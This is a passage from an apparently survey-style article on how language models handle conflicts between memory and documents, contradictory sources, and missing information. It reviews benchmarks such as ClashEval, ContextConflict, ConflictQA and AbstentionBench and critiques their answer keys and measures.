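Memory still interfered in one situation, when the wrong answer the model remembered also appeared in the document. For example, a model that remembered Beyoncé as the headliner of the Super Bowl 50 halftime show kept that answer after reading that Coldplay had headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. Models made this kind of mistake 1 to 11 percentage points more often when the document contained the wrong answer, depending on the model and the questions.

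To test whether seeing its own wrong answer in the prompt makes a model more likely to keep it, Kortukov and colleagues added that answer after the document under the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the rate at which Llama2-7B kept its mistake from 1.4% to 12.5%. Deleting part of the wrong answer from documents that contained it had a smaller effect, at most 1.8 percentage points, and often only replaced one error with another.

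### False documents against correct memories

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested models both when the document was wrong and the model's memory was right, and when the reverse was true. They asked 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and supplied a source document with each, either unchanged or with the answer altered by varying amounts. The table covers the questions where exactly one of the two, memory or document, was right.

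| Model (2024 or earlier) | False document, right memory: followed the document | False document, right memory: kept memory | True document, wrong memory: followed the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% |

The first column of figures shows conditional deference. GPT-4o gave up a correct memory for a false document in 61% of cases. When a true document contradicted a wrong memory, no model kept the memory in more than 7% of cases. Every model followed true documents more often than false ones, so they all distinguished between the two to some extent. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true corrections equally often, but Opus adopted only about half as many false values, which shows that a model can resist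 false documents without ignoring true ones.

Wu and colleagues found that models adopted a document's answer less often the further it was from their own. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when they gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. It also accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya". Models are therefore more likely to accept a subtle error, such as a dose 1.5 times the correct one, than an absurd one.

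Models also switched to the document's answer less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their original answer. An ideal reasoner would treat its prior odds in roughly the same way, though a model can also be confident in a wrong answer.

The answer key has some flaws. GPT-4o wrote the questions from web pages, and one of the printed examples gives 49 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 meters of speed skating, which would mean skating at about 200 meters per second. Errors like this add noise to the percentages, but they can't easily explain the large differences between models that answered the same questions.

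### The same knowledge in different tasks

All these experiments asked for one answer to a factual question. Sun and colleagues had objected that such work assumes the document should prevail. They kept the facts the same and changed the task. They first asked each model, in several wordings, to choose between two answers, and kept only the questions it answered consistently. They then prepared one passage that agreed with the model's answer and two that contradicted it, one plausible and one implausible. If a model answered that boulders had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the implausible passage might attribute them to an alien dance party.

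Passages that contradicted what the models had learned made little difference when the models only had to copy the sentence that answered the question. They lowered all six models' scores when the models had to answer from the passage alone, using their own words or some inference. GPT-5.2 (December 2025), the newest model in these experiments, scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages consistent with what it had learned.

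A third task required the model to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 was right 89% of the time when the passage matched what it had learned, 34% when a plausible passage contradicted it, and 72% when the passage was implausible. The same model therefore relied too much on memory in one task and too much on the document in another, so either task alone would give a misleading picture of how it handles conflicting evidence.

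This also explains why rationales have a mixed effect. A rationale here is an explanation written into the document, separate from the explanation the model had to give for its choice in every version of these tasks. It makes the document more persuasive, which helps when the model should answer from the passage but hurts when it should answer from memory. For Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model, adding a rationale to a plausible contradicting passage raised accuracy on the passage-only task from 70% to 86% and lowered it on the memory-only task from 26% to 4%. Four of the five open models improved on the first task, and all five got worse on the second.

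Repeating the passage until it was equally long also helped with the passage-only task, and it hurt performance on the memory-only task less. However, in a test with two conflicting passages, where the right response was to report both answers, repeating the contradicting passage raised the share of errors in which models gave only that passage's answer from 23% to 48%.

Sun and colleagues report that the pattern held when they made the instructions weaker or stronger. But in that check, Mistral-7B did better on the passage-only task when a plausible passage contradicted its memory (58%) than when the passage agreed with it (45%), the reverse of the main result. Contradicting passages did again hurt performance on the memory-only task.

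The finding affects how these experiments are graded, because many researchers use a language model to grade answers. A grader should compare the response with the answer key, but it can also draw on what it learned in training. In one case, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the key was "Yes". The response agreed but repeated its document's advice to apply motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 responses, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The human graders' agreement with each other was 0.90.

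### Reasoning from an updated fact

A model may accept a new fact and still fail to use it. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested this with a benchmark called TRACK, which has 500 problems in each of three areas:

- Wiki problems link several facts, as in "Where was the spouse of the current UK Prime Minister born?" A model that still takes Rishi Sunak to be prime minister will start from the wrong person.
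- Code problems need the current versions of software functions, where a model may remember one that has since been withdrawn.
- Math problems depend on intermediate steps that a model may get wrong.

The researchers asked each model about every required fact ten times and counted the fact as unknown unless the model's most common answer was right. They then put the unknown facts in the prompt. The table shows the share of final answers that were right before and after the facts were added.

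| Model | Wiki | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 33% → 34% | 29% → 27% | 40% → 40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% → 92% | 40% → 41% | 85% → 87% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% → 94% | 48% → 49% | 94% → 99% |

Providing the missing facts made a large difference to the wiki results for two of the three models but little difference to the code results. The difficulty with code seems to be the programming itself. When o4-mini, a reasoning model, received the missing facts, its reasoning included all the required ones in 77% of code problems, but it both included them and wrote a working program in only 41%.

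Feng and colleagues report that models can perform worse with updated facts than without them, but their results only partly support this. When they added each problem's missing facts to the prompt and changed nothing else, every decline was within the margin of error. The clear declines came when they also changed something else. For example, Llama 3.2 11B's math accuracy fell from 40% to 23% with MeLLo, a method that splits a question into parts and looks up facts for each, but the method itself may have caused the drop, rather than the added facts.

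A second kind of decline appears only on a stricter measure that Feng and colleagues also use, which requires a right answer and reasoning that contains every expected fact. On math problems, Qwen3 1.7B fell from 48% to 7% on this measure when it received the facts and also wrote out longer reasoning, while its final-answer accuracy rose from 59% to 76%. More of its right answers came from reasoning that left out some of the expected facts.

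Irrelevant updates did more harm. When the prompt held the missing facts for all 500 wiki problems, Qwen3 1.7B's strict score dropped from 84% to 22%, compared with 4.5% without any facts. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 71%. Small Qwen3 models using long reasoning were the clearest cases of models scoring lower with all the facts than with none. The 4B model scored 3.5% with all the facts and long reasoning, and 7.7% with neither.

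TRACK is also a weaker test of conflict than its design suggests, because many of the wiki facts postdate the models' training. If a model has no answer to a question, the document doesn't contradict anything the model learned. The large gains there may partly reflect how easily models fill gaps in their knowledge rather than how readily they give up beliefs.

### Stubborn or gullible?

When a single, coherent document contradicts what a model learned, the model tends to follow the document. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, models accepted most of the well-written falsehoods, and in those by Kortukov and colleagues, models rarely kept a wrong answer when the document corrected it. But models don't follow true and false documents equally. Every model in ClashEval followed true documents more often than false ones.

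Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, examined what determines whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt, using 31 openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their basic prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. They ran 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries, plus smaller sets on topics like companies and books. On average, the models gave the answer learned in training 24% of the time, ranging from 7% for company founders and headquarters to 58% for official languages. A low figure does not always mean that a model followed the prompt, because several small models could not name any of the book authors even without a conflict.

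Larger models answered from memory instead of the document more often, as in Longpre and colleagues' experiment, but the strength of the effect varied between model families. Kortukov and colleagues cite research on GPT-3 models that found the opposite, so size alone does not reliably predict which source a model will follow.

In 17 of the 31 models, the remembered capital also prevailed clearly more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. Xie and colleagues had found a similar pattern in GPT-4, which kept its remembered answer about 80% of the time on the most popular subjects when given one passage supporting that answer and one contradicting it. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these two models trained on so much text that they firmly learned facts about even rarely mentioned countries. Alternatively, general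 word counts may be a poor estimate of how often each country appeared in the models' training data.

Post-training raised the use of memory by 21 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3 but lowered it by 13 points in Qwen3. The form of the question could matter more than any of these factors. For Qwen3-14B, switching from a question-and-answer format to an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of remembered answers by 95 points.

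Expanding the false statement into a fluent passage made all 31 models more likely to adopt it, by a median of 19 points. Irrelevant text also changed how often models adopted the statement, so this increase may not show that they treated the extra detail as evidence. When the researchers left the false statement unchanged but put a paragraph about plant cells between it and the question, the share of answers that followed the statement rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, a small research model. The share fell by up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in some Ministral-3 models. A paragraph about plant cells is not evidence about a country's capital, so an ideal reasoner would have given the same answer with or without it.

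## Experiments where documents contradict each other

When two documents contradict each other, a model cannot choose an answer just by trusting its context, because the context supports both. It has to find a reason to prefer one document, explain how both can be right, or report the disagreement. Researchers usually test this by planting contradictions in the documents, and how to interpret a score depends on whether the documents contain any reason to prefer one of them.

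### Six types of conflict

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues released ContextConflict, a benchmark of 5,781 samples from ten older datasets. About 70% of the samples keep their original text. For the rest, GPT-5 wrote conflicting evidence or added dates, but the answer keys came from the older datasets or from human annotators.

Three of the six types have one correct answer: misinformation (some documents are false), temporal (the facts changed over time) and inferential (lines of reasoning lead to different conclusions). The table shows the share of correct answers.

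| Model | Temporal | Misinformation | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 43.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.9% | 54.6% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 38.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.5% | 51.4% | 44.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.2% | 51.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |

All seven models are older than the best models of December 2026. Their scores depend on more than how well a conflict is hidden. Most models did better on the temporal questions than on the inferential ones, even though about 94% of the temporal conflicts are implicit, compared with 25% of the inferential ones. The inferential questions may be harder partly because their samples contain, on average, more than twice as many pieces of evidence.

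Yang and colleagues report no human accuracy on these questions, so it is unclear how far the models fall short of a careful reader. Some of the published samples also have doubtful answer keys. In one, the model must decide whether Miroslav Venhoda, a Czech choral conductor, loved music, and may answer "Uncertain" only if different pieces of evidence lead to conflicting results. The evidence includes statements that some musicians love music and that a scholar of chant may have other motives. The answer key is "Uncertain", but the evidence leaves the question open without leading to conflicting results.

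Another sample question is which university Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. The expected answer is Macquarie University, because a document from 2038 describes him as a researcher who had spent 14 years there. A model that distinguished working at a university from attending it would be marked wrong.

In one misinformation sample, the question is whether a drug treatment reduces lung scarring in mice. One true statement supports "Yes", and two false statements in the same scientific style support "No". Nothing in the statements shows which answer is right, so the context is insufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. A model needs outside knowledge to answer and would be marked wrong for abstaining.

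Three samples are too few to show how common such problems are. Two annotators independently checked the inferential and temporal samples whose answers the edits might have changed, but the researchers audited only 30% of the altered misinformation samples. The differences between models are more informative than the absolute scores, since every model answered the same questions.

### Measuring how evenly a summary uses its documents

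The other three types involve ambiguous names, different levels of detail and differing perspectives. For these, the model writes a short response that should draw on every document, and Yang and colleagues score how evenly it does so. Their balance score uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

One sample asks what Peter Cusack is known for and supplies two documents, one about a musician and one about a rugby league player. To score a response, a small separate model calculates how predictable its wording is when it can see neither document, only one of them, or both. Suppose the average log-probabilities, where numbers closer to zero mean more predictable text, are as follows:

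- neither document: −3.0
- musician only: −1.7
- rugby player only: −2.5
- both documents: −1.4

Adding the musician's document improves the value by 1.3 when the context is empty and by 1.1 when the other document is already there, so its contribution is the average, 1.2. The rugby player's document contributes (0.5 + 0.3)/2, or 0.4. The musician's document therefore gets 75% of the credit and the rugby player's gets 25%. With two documents, the balance score is the gap between these shares, here 50 on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 100 (all from one document). With more documents, the method averages over every combination and measures the inequality of the shares.

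Average scores ranged from 20 for GPT-5 on documents with different levels of detail to 42 for Llama 3.1 8B on documents with ambiguous names. A summary can be faithful to the evidence but still rely mostly on one document. For example, on documents with differing perspectives, the evidence supported 92.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's claims, but the model's balance score was 34.5.

On 108 responses, the score agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but agreement was only moderate in both cases (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5). The score also measures balance between documents, not between positions. If four of six documents supported a longer school day, a response that used all six equally would give that side two-thirds of the influence.

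### Answers that hide the conflict

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, tested whether models mention a conflict without being asked. They hid three incompatible statements in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. In one version, each statement names a different city (Fyrundell, Zequarith or Dralveth) as the capital of an invented country, Xaltruvia. No answer is correct, so a good response reports the disagreement.

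Ten models gave a single name 83% of the time on average, with rates from 65% for Qwen2.5-32B to 98% for Gemma-2-9B. They mentioned more than one name in 14% of cases and declined or expressed uncertainty in only 3%. But in a pilot test with 50 texts, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the contradiction and usually refused to choose. The researchers left these larger models out of the main experiment, partly to save money, so its averages describe small and medium-sized models.

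In the talk *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı (2026) uses the title phrase for this failure, in which a model gives one answer without revealing that its context also supports another. Unlike in an ordinary hallucination, part of the context does support the answer, so a user who checks the cited passage will find the answer there and have no reason to suspect a problem.

Newer models can also fail to report both sides of a conflict. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) gave models a collection of news articles containing two different names for the same role, such as the original singer of an invented band. GPT-5.2 reported both names in none of 2,400 queries when the text was about 1,000 words long, and in 13 of 2,400 when it was about 25,000 words long.

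However, the test made models unlikely to report conflicts. The prompt ended with "Answer with only the full name", and the reasoning models ran at their lowest thinking effort setting. When the researchers removed that instruction in a smaller test, models reported more conflicts but still missed a large majority. Östling and Kurfalı also cite an experiment in which top models, told to look for contradictions and reason step by step, found about 60% of the planted ones.

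A model that gives a single answer may still have detected the conflict. Kurfalı suggests that a model might never represent the conflict internally, represent it and then lose it, or represent it while something else, such as repetition, determines the answer. Telling these cases apart requires measurements inside the model, which Yang and colleagues also made.

### Text against linked facts

Many systems combine ordinary documents with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked entries such as "Richard Nixon – place of death – New York City". In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built ConflictQA, a benchmark in which the text and the graph disagree about a real fact because the researchers made one of them false. They warned models in the prompt that the evidence might conflict.

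The researchers tested 12 models on 802 questions that either the text or the graph could answer alone. The main score, exact match, requires the model to list all the correct answers and nothing else. False graph entries lowered scores more than false text did in every model. GPT-5.1 scored 87% when the sources agreed, 32% when the graph was wrong and 52% when the text was wrong. The largest drop was in Qwen3-8B, which fell from 76% to 8% when the graph was wrong.

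Another 430 questions required a model to combine information from the text and the graph. For example, a question might ask where the film that won the 2018 Golden Lion was shot when only the graph names the winner. On these questions, false text lowered the scores of 10 of the 12 models more than false graph entries did. False text reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score from 64% to 22%.

A model can score this low on exact match without believing the false source every time. When asked where Nixon died, GPT-4o listed both New York City and Los Angeles, the false answer from the text. Exact match counts this as a complete failure, although reporting both answers is reasonable if nothing in the documents settles the conflict. A model could settle it from memory, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure what each model already knew. F1, which gives partial credit, fell less. GPT-5.1's F1 was 47% with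 a wrong graph and 68% with wrong text.

Asking models to reason step by step often made them rely more on the text and less on the graph. This helped 11 of the 12 models when the graph was wrong, but the effect was mixed when the text was wrong. On the Nixon question, GPT-4o reasoned that the text was more reliable because it was more detailed, and answered Los Angeles. This resembles the earlier finding that models adopt a false statement more readily when it is presented as a fluent passage.

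Zhao and colleagues' remedy, XoT, first has the model list every answer the evidence supports and write a short explanation for each, without judging them. The model then compares the explanations and chooses an answer. The table shows exact-match scores before and after XoT on the questions that either source could answer.

| Model | Sources agree | Graph wrong | Text wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 33% → 43% | 47% → 42% |
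| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 36% → 40% | 44% → 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79% | 33% → 37% | 40% → 37% |
| o3-mini | 87% | 38% → 40% | 53% → 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 8% → 13% | 52% → 22% |
| Open-Mistral-7B | 66% | 13% → 9% | 47% → 18% |

XoT made the four stronger models about equally accurate whichever source was wrong, so it seems to have removed their preference for the graph. It did much less to help them identify which source was right. If each source is wrong equally often, GPT-4o gains about 3 points on average, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking gain nothing, and the other three models lose. On questions that required both sources, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking each gained about 5 points on average, but the two small models again did worse overall with XoT.

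### Repetition and apparent credibility

In Kurfalı and Östling's experiment, repeating an answer within a single text made every model more likely to choose it. In their baseline layout, stating an answer five times instead of once multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.3 for Llama 3.3 70B and by 63 for Llama 3.1 8B.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated the effect of repetition from the effect of the number of sources. They gave 13 openly available models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

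Every model favored a table with a named source over one without. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users, and all of them favored newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Repetition could outweigh these preferences, as the researchers showed by setting one government table against social media in three ways:

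- Two social media users each supplied the same table. All the models now favored the social media answer, and their preferences had shifted by 34 points on average.
- One table named both users as its sources. The models kept their preference for the government, with an average shift of only 6 points.
- One user supplied the same table twice. The models again favored the social media answer, with an average shift of 30 points.

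An ideal reasoner would do almost the reverse, because a second independent user adds evidence and a second copy from the same user does not. The models responded mainly to the amount of repeated text. Schuster and colleagues also told models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition, which weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%.

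The models also seldom abstained when they had no basis for choosing. They were shown two equally plausible tables with no named sources and could answer "Can't be answered". Only Qwen2.5-32B gave that option more than half of the probability, and the three OLMo-2 models gave it 1% or less. These results come from the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, and the models could not reason first.

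Schuster and colleagues used invented facts so that a model's memory could not affect its choice between documents. With real facts, whether a document agrees with the model's memory also affects the choice, as it did in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

Some influences on a model's choice have nothing to do with evidence. Östling and Kurfalı swapped the languages of two conflicting statements and checked whether the model's answer changed too. Most models chose the Russian statement less often than chance, and several favored Chinese. Models also tended to prefer the language of the question. According to Kurfalı, the models could retrieve names from collections written entirely in Russian, so poor comprehension does not explain the bias against Russian. In the experiment with Xaltruvia, even the spelling of the invented names affected which name a model chose.

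### Earlier or later evidence

Yang and colleagues found that all seven of their models relied more on earlier documents when writing summaries. For questions about ambiguous names, the first document received 69% of the credit in Llama 3.1 8B's responses. With about three documents per question, an even share would be about a third. When the researchers shuffled the documents, whichever came first still received 59%, so position mattered regardless of content.

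*ConflictBank* (2024), an older benchmark with conflicts from misinformation, changes over time and differences in meaning, reportedly found that larger models favor later evidence. This result and the one from ContextConflict may both be right, because the tasks differ. ContextConflict measures order effects in summaries of several valid documents, and a summary may start with the first document and give it more space. The same model might not choose the first document if it had to give a single answer.

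The position of the documents in the prompt also matters. Kurfalı and Östling tested Llama 3.1 8B too, and in their figures its preference reversed with the layout. When the three statements stood together at the start of the text, the odds of choosing the first one were about eight times the odds of choosing the last. When the statements were spread out near the end, just before the question, the model favored the last one by about 14 to 1. A short set of documents directly before a question could produce either pattern, depending on whether the model responds more to the start of the prompt or to the words nearest the question.

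The effect of document order also varies between models. In ConflictQA, Qwen3-8B's F1 was 20 points higher when the correct text came before the false graph entry, while DeepSeek-V3.2's was 8 points lower. Order changed o3-mini's score by less than a point. *How Does LLM Process Conflicting Information* (2025) found that conflicting information had a stronger effect on the tested model's internal processing when it came first, perhaps because models give extra attention to the start of their input. That could explain why some models favor early evidence, but evidence at the end has more influence in other models and layouts. To isolate the cause, researchers would need to test the same models on both tasks, with the same documents in every order.

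### Rules that cannot all hold

The premises of a logic problem can also contradict each other, and the credibility of sources then plays no part. In one problem from *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025), Anne is green or blue, green people and blue people are cold, cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice. It follows that Anne is cold, rough, young and nice. The researchers then added that Anne is not cold or not nice, so the premises could no longer all be true.

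Three small models, BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama, solved all of the original problems but none of the contradictory versions. Bao and colleagues call this "logic inertia" because the models keep applying the rules as if nothing had changed. GPT-4o did the same. When told that A implies B, that A is true and that B is false, it often noted the inconsistency but still concluded that B was true.

The scores depend on an unusual convention in which the answer key marks every statement "False" once the premises contradict each other, even "Anne is rough", which the added premise does not mention. The answer "the premises are inconsistent" would be more informative but would not match the key. The small models' 0% and GPT-4o's 56% are also not comparable, because the first counts a problem as correct only if all its answers are right, while the second counts individual questions. Some of GPT-4o's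 errors may have occurred because its prompt, which the paper does not give, did not explain the convention.

Bao and colleagues then trained models to check the premises before deducing anything, and to stop if they found a contradiction. Fine-tuning Qwen2-1.5B on worked examples that included this check gave 99% accuracy on the original problems and 71% on the contradictory ones. Further training that rewarded stopping over continuing raised both to 100%. A stage meant to make the model treat equivalent wordings alike then reduced accuracy on contradictory problems to 34%, because it also made the model less sensitive to changes that should alter the answer. Reinforcement learning using a program that computed the correct answer restored it to 100%. The full method also reached 100% with Qwen3-8B.

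It is less certain that the checking step produced the results. A model trained on varied examples without that step scored only 53% on the original problems, which suggests that the step helps. But the paper reports that model's score on contradictions as 97% in one table and 0% in another. All the training and test problems also come from one template.

Bao and colleagues tested a smaller model on ordinary sentences from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that agree, contradict each other or do neither. With the full method, the model identified 89% of the contradictions, compared with 34% after standard fine-tuning. The test included only contradictory pairs, so a model that reported a contradiction every time would have scored 100%.

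## Tests where needed information is missing

A model can also make mistakes when every document in its context is true, if the context lacks a fact that the answer depends on. Some researchers study this by sorting ordinary search results according to whether they contain enough information to answer the question. Others start with a complete question and delete information the answer requires, so they know the remaining question can't be answered.

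### Sorting questions by whether the documents suffice

In 2024, Joren and colleagues worked mainly with existing benchmarks and search results. To apply their definition of sufficient context to more than a thousand questions, they needed an automatic rater, a language model that decides whether the documents supplied with a question are sufficient to answer it. They tested candidates on 115 cases that people had labeled. Many were hard because the documents mentioned the person or place in the question without giving the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled 93% of the cases correctly when its prompt included a worked example, and 87% without one. Searching the documents for the correct answer gave the right label in 81% of cases, but this method requires an answer key.

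The rater found that popular benchmarks often supply too little information. In Musique, for example, each question requires two to four linked facts and comes with 20 passages, but the rater judged the passages insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Allowing longer contexts barely changed the results, so the researchers' length limit was not the cause.

When the documents were insufficient, the models of that time often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Gemma 2 27B, the smallest of the four main models, generally did this most often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it also gave fewer right answers. Even when the documents were sufficient, some answers were marked wrong, sometimes because the model combined the facts wrongly and sometimes only because the document disagreed with the answer key.

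Adding documents also made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The share fell from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. Some drop is desirable, because documents let a model answer questions it otherwise couldn't. But Joren and colleagues suggest that documents may also make a model more confident even when they don't contain the answer.

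### Right answers from insufficient documents

In the same experiments, models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose documents the rater had labeled insufficient. This is a reason to doubt that a model should abstain whenever its documents are insufficient.

Memory explains many of these answers. One test question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The documents list the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the model must recall the role from memory. Models still answered some questions correctly when the documents were insufficient, even after the researchers excluded every question that the model could answer without documents.

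Other right answers come more from luck or inference. A guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. A model may choose the intended meaning of an ambiguous question by chance. It may also correctly assume a link that the documents leave out, such as that the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Sometimes the rater or the model that graded the answers made a mistake.

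A rule of always abstaining when documents are insufficient would therefore discard many right answers. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 such questions right and 35 wrong, and abstains on 15. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, the model scores 15 without the rule and 0 with it. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model scores −55, so always abstaining would be better. The rule makes sense only when errors are heavily penalized or the model seldom guesses right. Joren and colleagues instead combine the rater's label with the model's confidence to decide which answers to withhold.

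### Six reasons to abstain

Missing information is only one reason a question may have no definite answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and grouped them by the reason for abstaining:

- Unknown answer: nobody knows, as with future events and unsolved problems.
- False premise: the question assumes something untrue.
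- Stale knowledge: the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- Subjective question: the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- Underspecified context: the material supplied with the question lacks a necessary detail.
- Underspecified intent: the question doesn't make clear what the user wants to know.

In one example, a dog owner writes that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The answer is 50 mg for a 10-kilogram dog and 150 mg for a 30-kilogram dog, so a model that assumes a weight could recommend several times the right dose. A reply counts as abstaining if it asks for the weight, answers only part of the question, or adds a relevant caveat, so the test is fairly lenient.

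The main score is recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should. Llama 3.1 8B judged the responses and was right on 88% of those that people had also labeled. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did not beat them overall. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

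Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on math and science questions, where the training made s1.1 more accurate on the answerable ones. Letting s1.1 reason longer also raised its accuracy but either left abstention unchanged or reduced it. For o1, the effect of more reasoning was mixed.

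Two pairs are a small sample, but a third series of models, Tülu 3, supports the result. Its developers released a version after each stage of post-training, which helps locate the cause. The first stages, which used example answers and human preferences, improved abstention for most of the six reasons but reduced it for underspecified contexts. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example answers included few such questions. The last stage, RL that rewarded answers a program could check, then lowered abstention. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that rewarding only right answers encourages guessing.

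A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly increasing needless abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt fixes what they see as the underlying problem, poor reasoning about uncertainty. But if an instruction alone makes a model abstain more often, the model must already have been able to recognize some cases where information was missing.

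### One missing number

Kirichenko and colleagues made math questions unanswerable by removing everything before the final question. Other researchers remove a single quantity, which is harder to notice. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem about a television advertisement that offers an appliance for three payments of $29.98. The question is how much a buyer would save, but the shipping and handling charge is missing.

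The payments add up to $89.94. If the store price is $99.99, the buyer saves $10.05 minus the shipping charge. The buyer would save $10.05 with free shipping and 6 cents with a $9.99 charge, but with a $12 charge the store would be cheaper. A good response would give this formula, say that the charge is missing, or ask for it. The model instead wrote that the charge was $9.99 and gave 6 as its final answer.

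The number may come partly from the model's memory of the original problem, because this problem is from SUM, a dataset that alters published competition problems. Presenting a remembered figure as part of the question would still be wrong, since the user may have a different purchase in mind.

Asking for the missing number is often more useful than declining to answer, but the model has to identify what is missing. QuestBench, a 2025 benchmark by Li, Kim and Wang, tests whether models can ask the right question to get the information a reasoning task requires.

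### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that supplies its own shipping charge may have failed to detect that the charge was missing, or it may have detected this and filled in a number anyway. Better detection would address the first failure but not the second, where the model needs to act on what it detected. Two groups of researchers tried to distinguish these two failures.

Liu and colleagues tested five openly available reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unanswerable problems from SUM. They instructed the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. Even so, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only 17% of the problems in the test set, and Qwen3-14B, the best of the five, did so on 54%.

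In many failures, the model never reached an answer. R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached no conclusion on 55% of the problems and invented an answer to another 28%. One problem used the symbol ⊗ for an undefined operation. A model wrote that the problem might lack information, then raised the question of whether the operation was associative, and kept returning to the same point until it reached the length limit.

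To find out what the models had noticed, the researchers interrupted their reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had failed to finish, it replied "I don't know" at one of these points. It did so less often when it went on to invent an answer. A probe trained on the models' activations also distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy was above 80% for most models.

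In another test, the researchers asked the models at each interruption to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often gave the right reason. This is weaker evidence, because the request revealed that the problem was unanswerable. It shows the models could often find the gap once they knew there was one.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, had a language model read each chain of thought and record whether the reasoning model explicitly recognized that information was missing. The questions came from a set of problems with missing premises and from four parts of AbstentionBench, including MediQ.

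Before any special training, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking overlooked the missing information in about 47% of the incomplete questions, noticed it but answered anyway in 32%, and abstained on 21%. The figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B were about 55%, 27% and 19%. Both models overlooked the missing information more often than they noticed it and answered anyway, although the paper concentrates on the second failure.

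### Two remedies

Liu and colleagues' remedy works without retraining the model. After each reasoning step, the probe estimates whether the problem is unanswerable. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system inserts an instruction to make no assumptions and, if anything is missing, to stop and reply "I don't know". The system can also end the reasoning early. The table shows results on SUM for three of the five models, before and after the remedy.

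| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Never finished | Right on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
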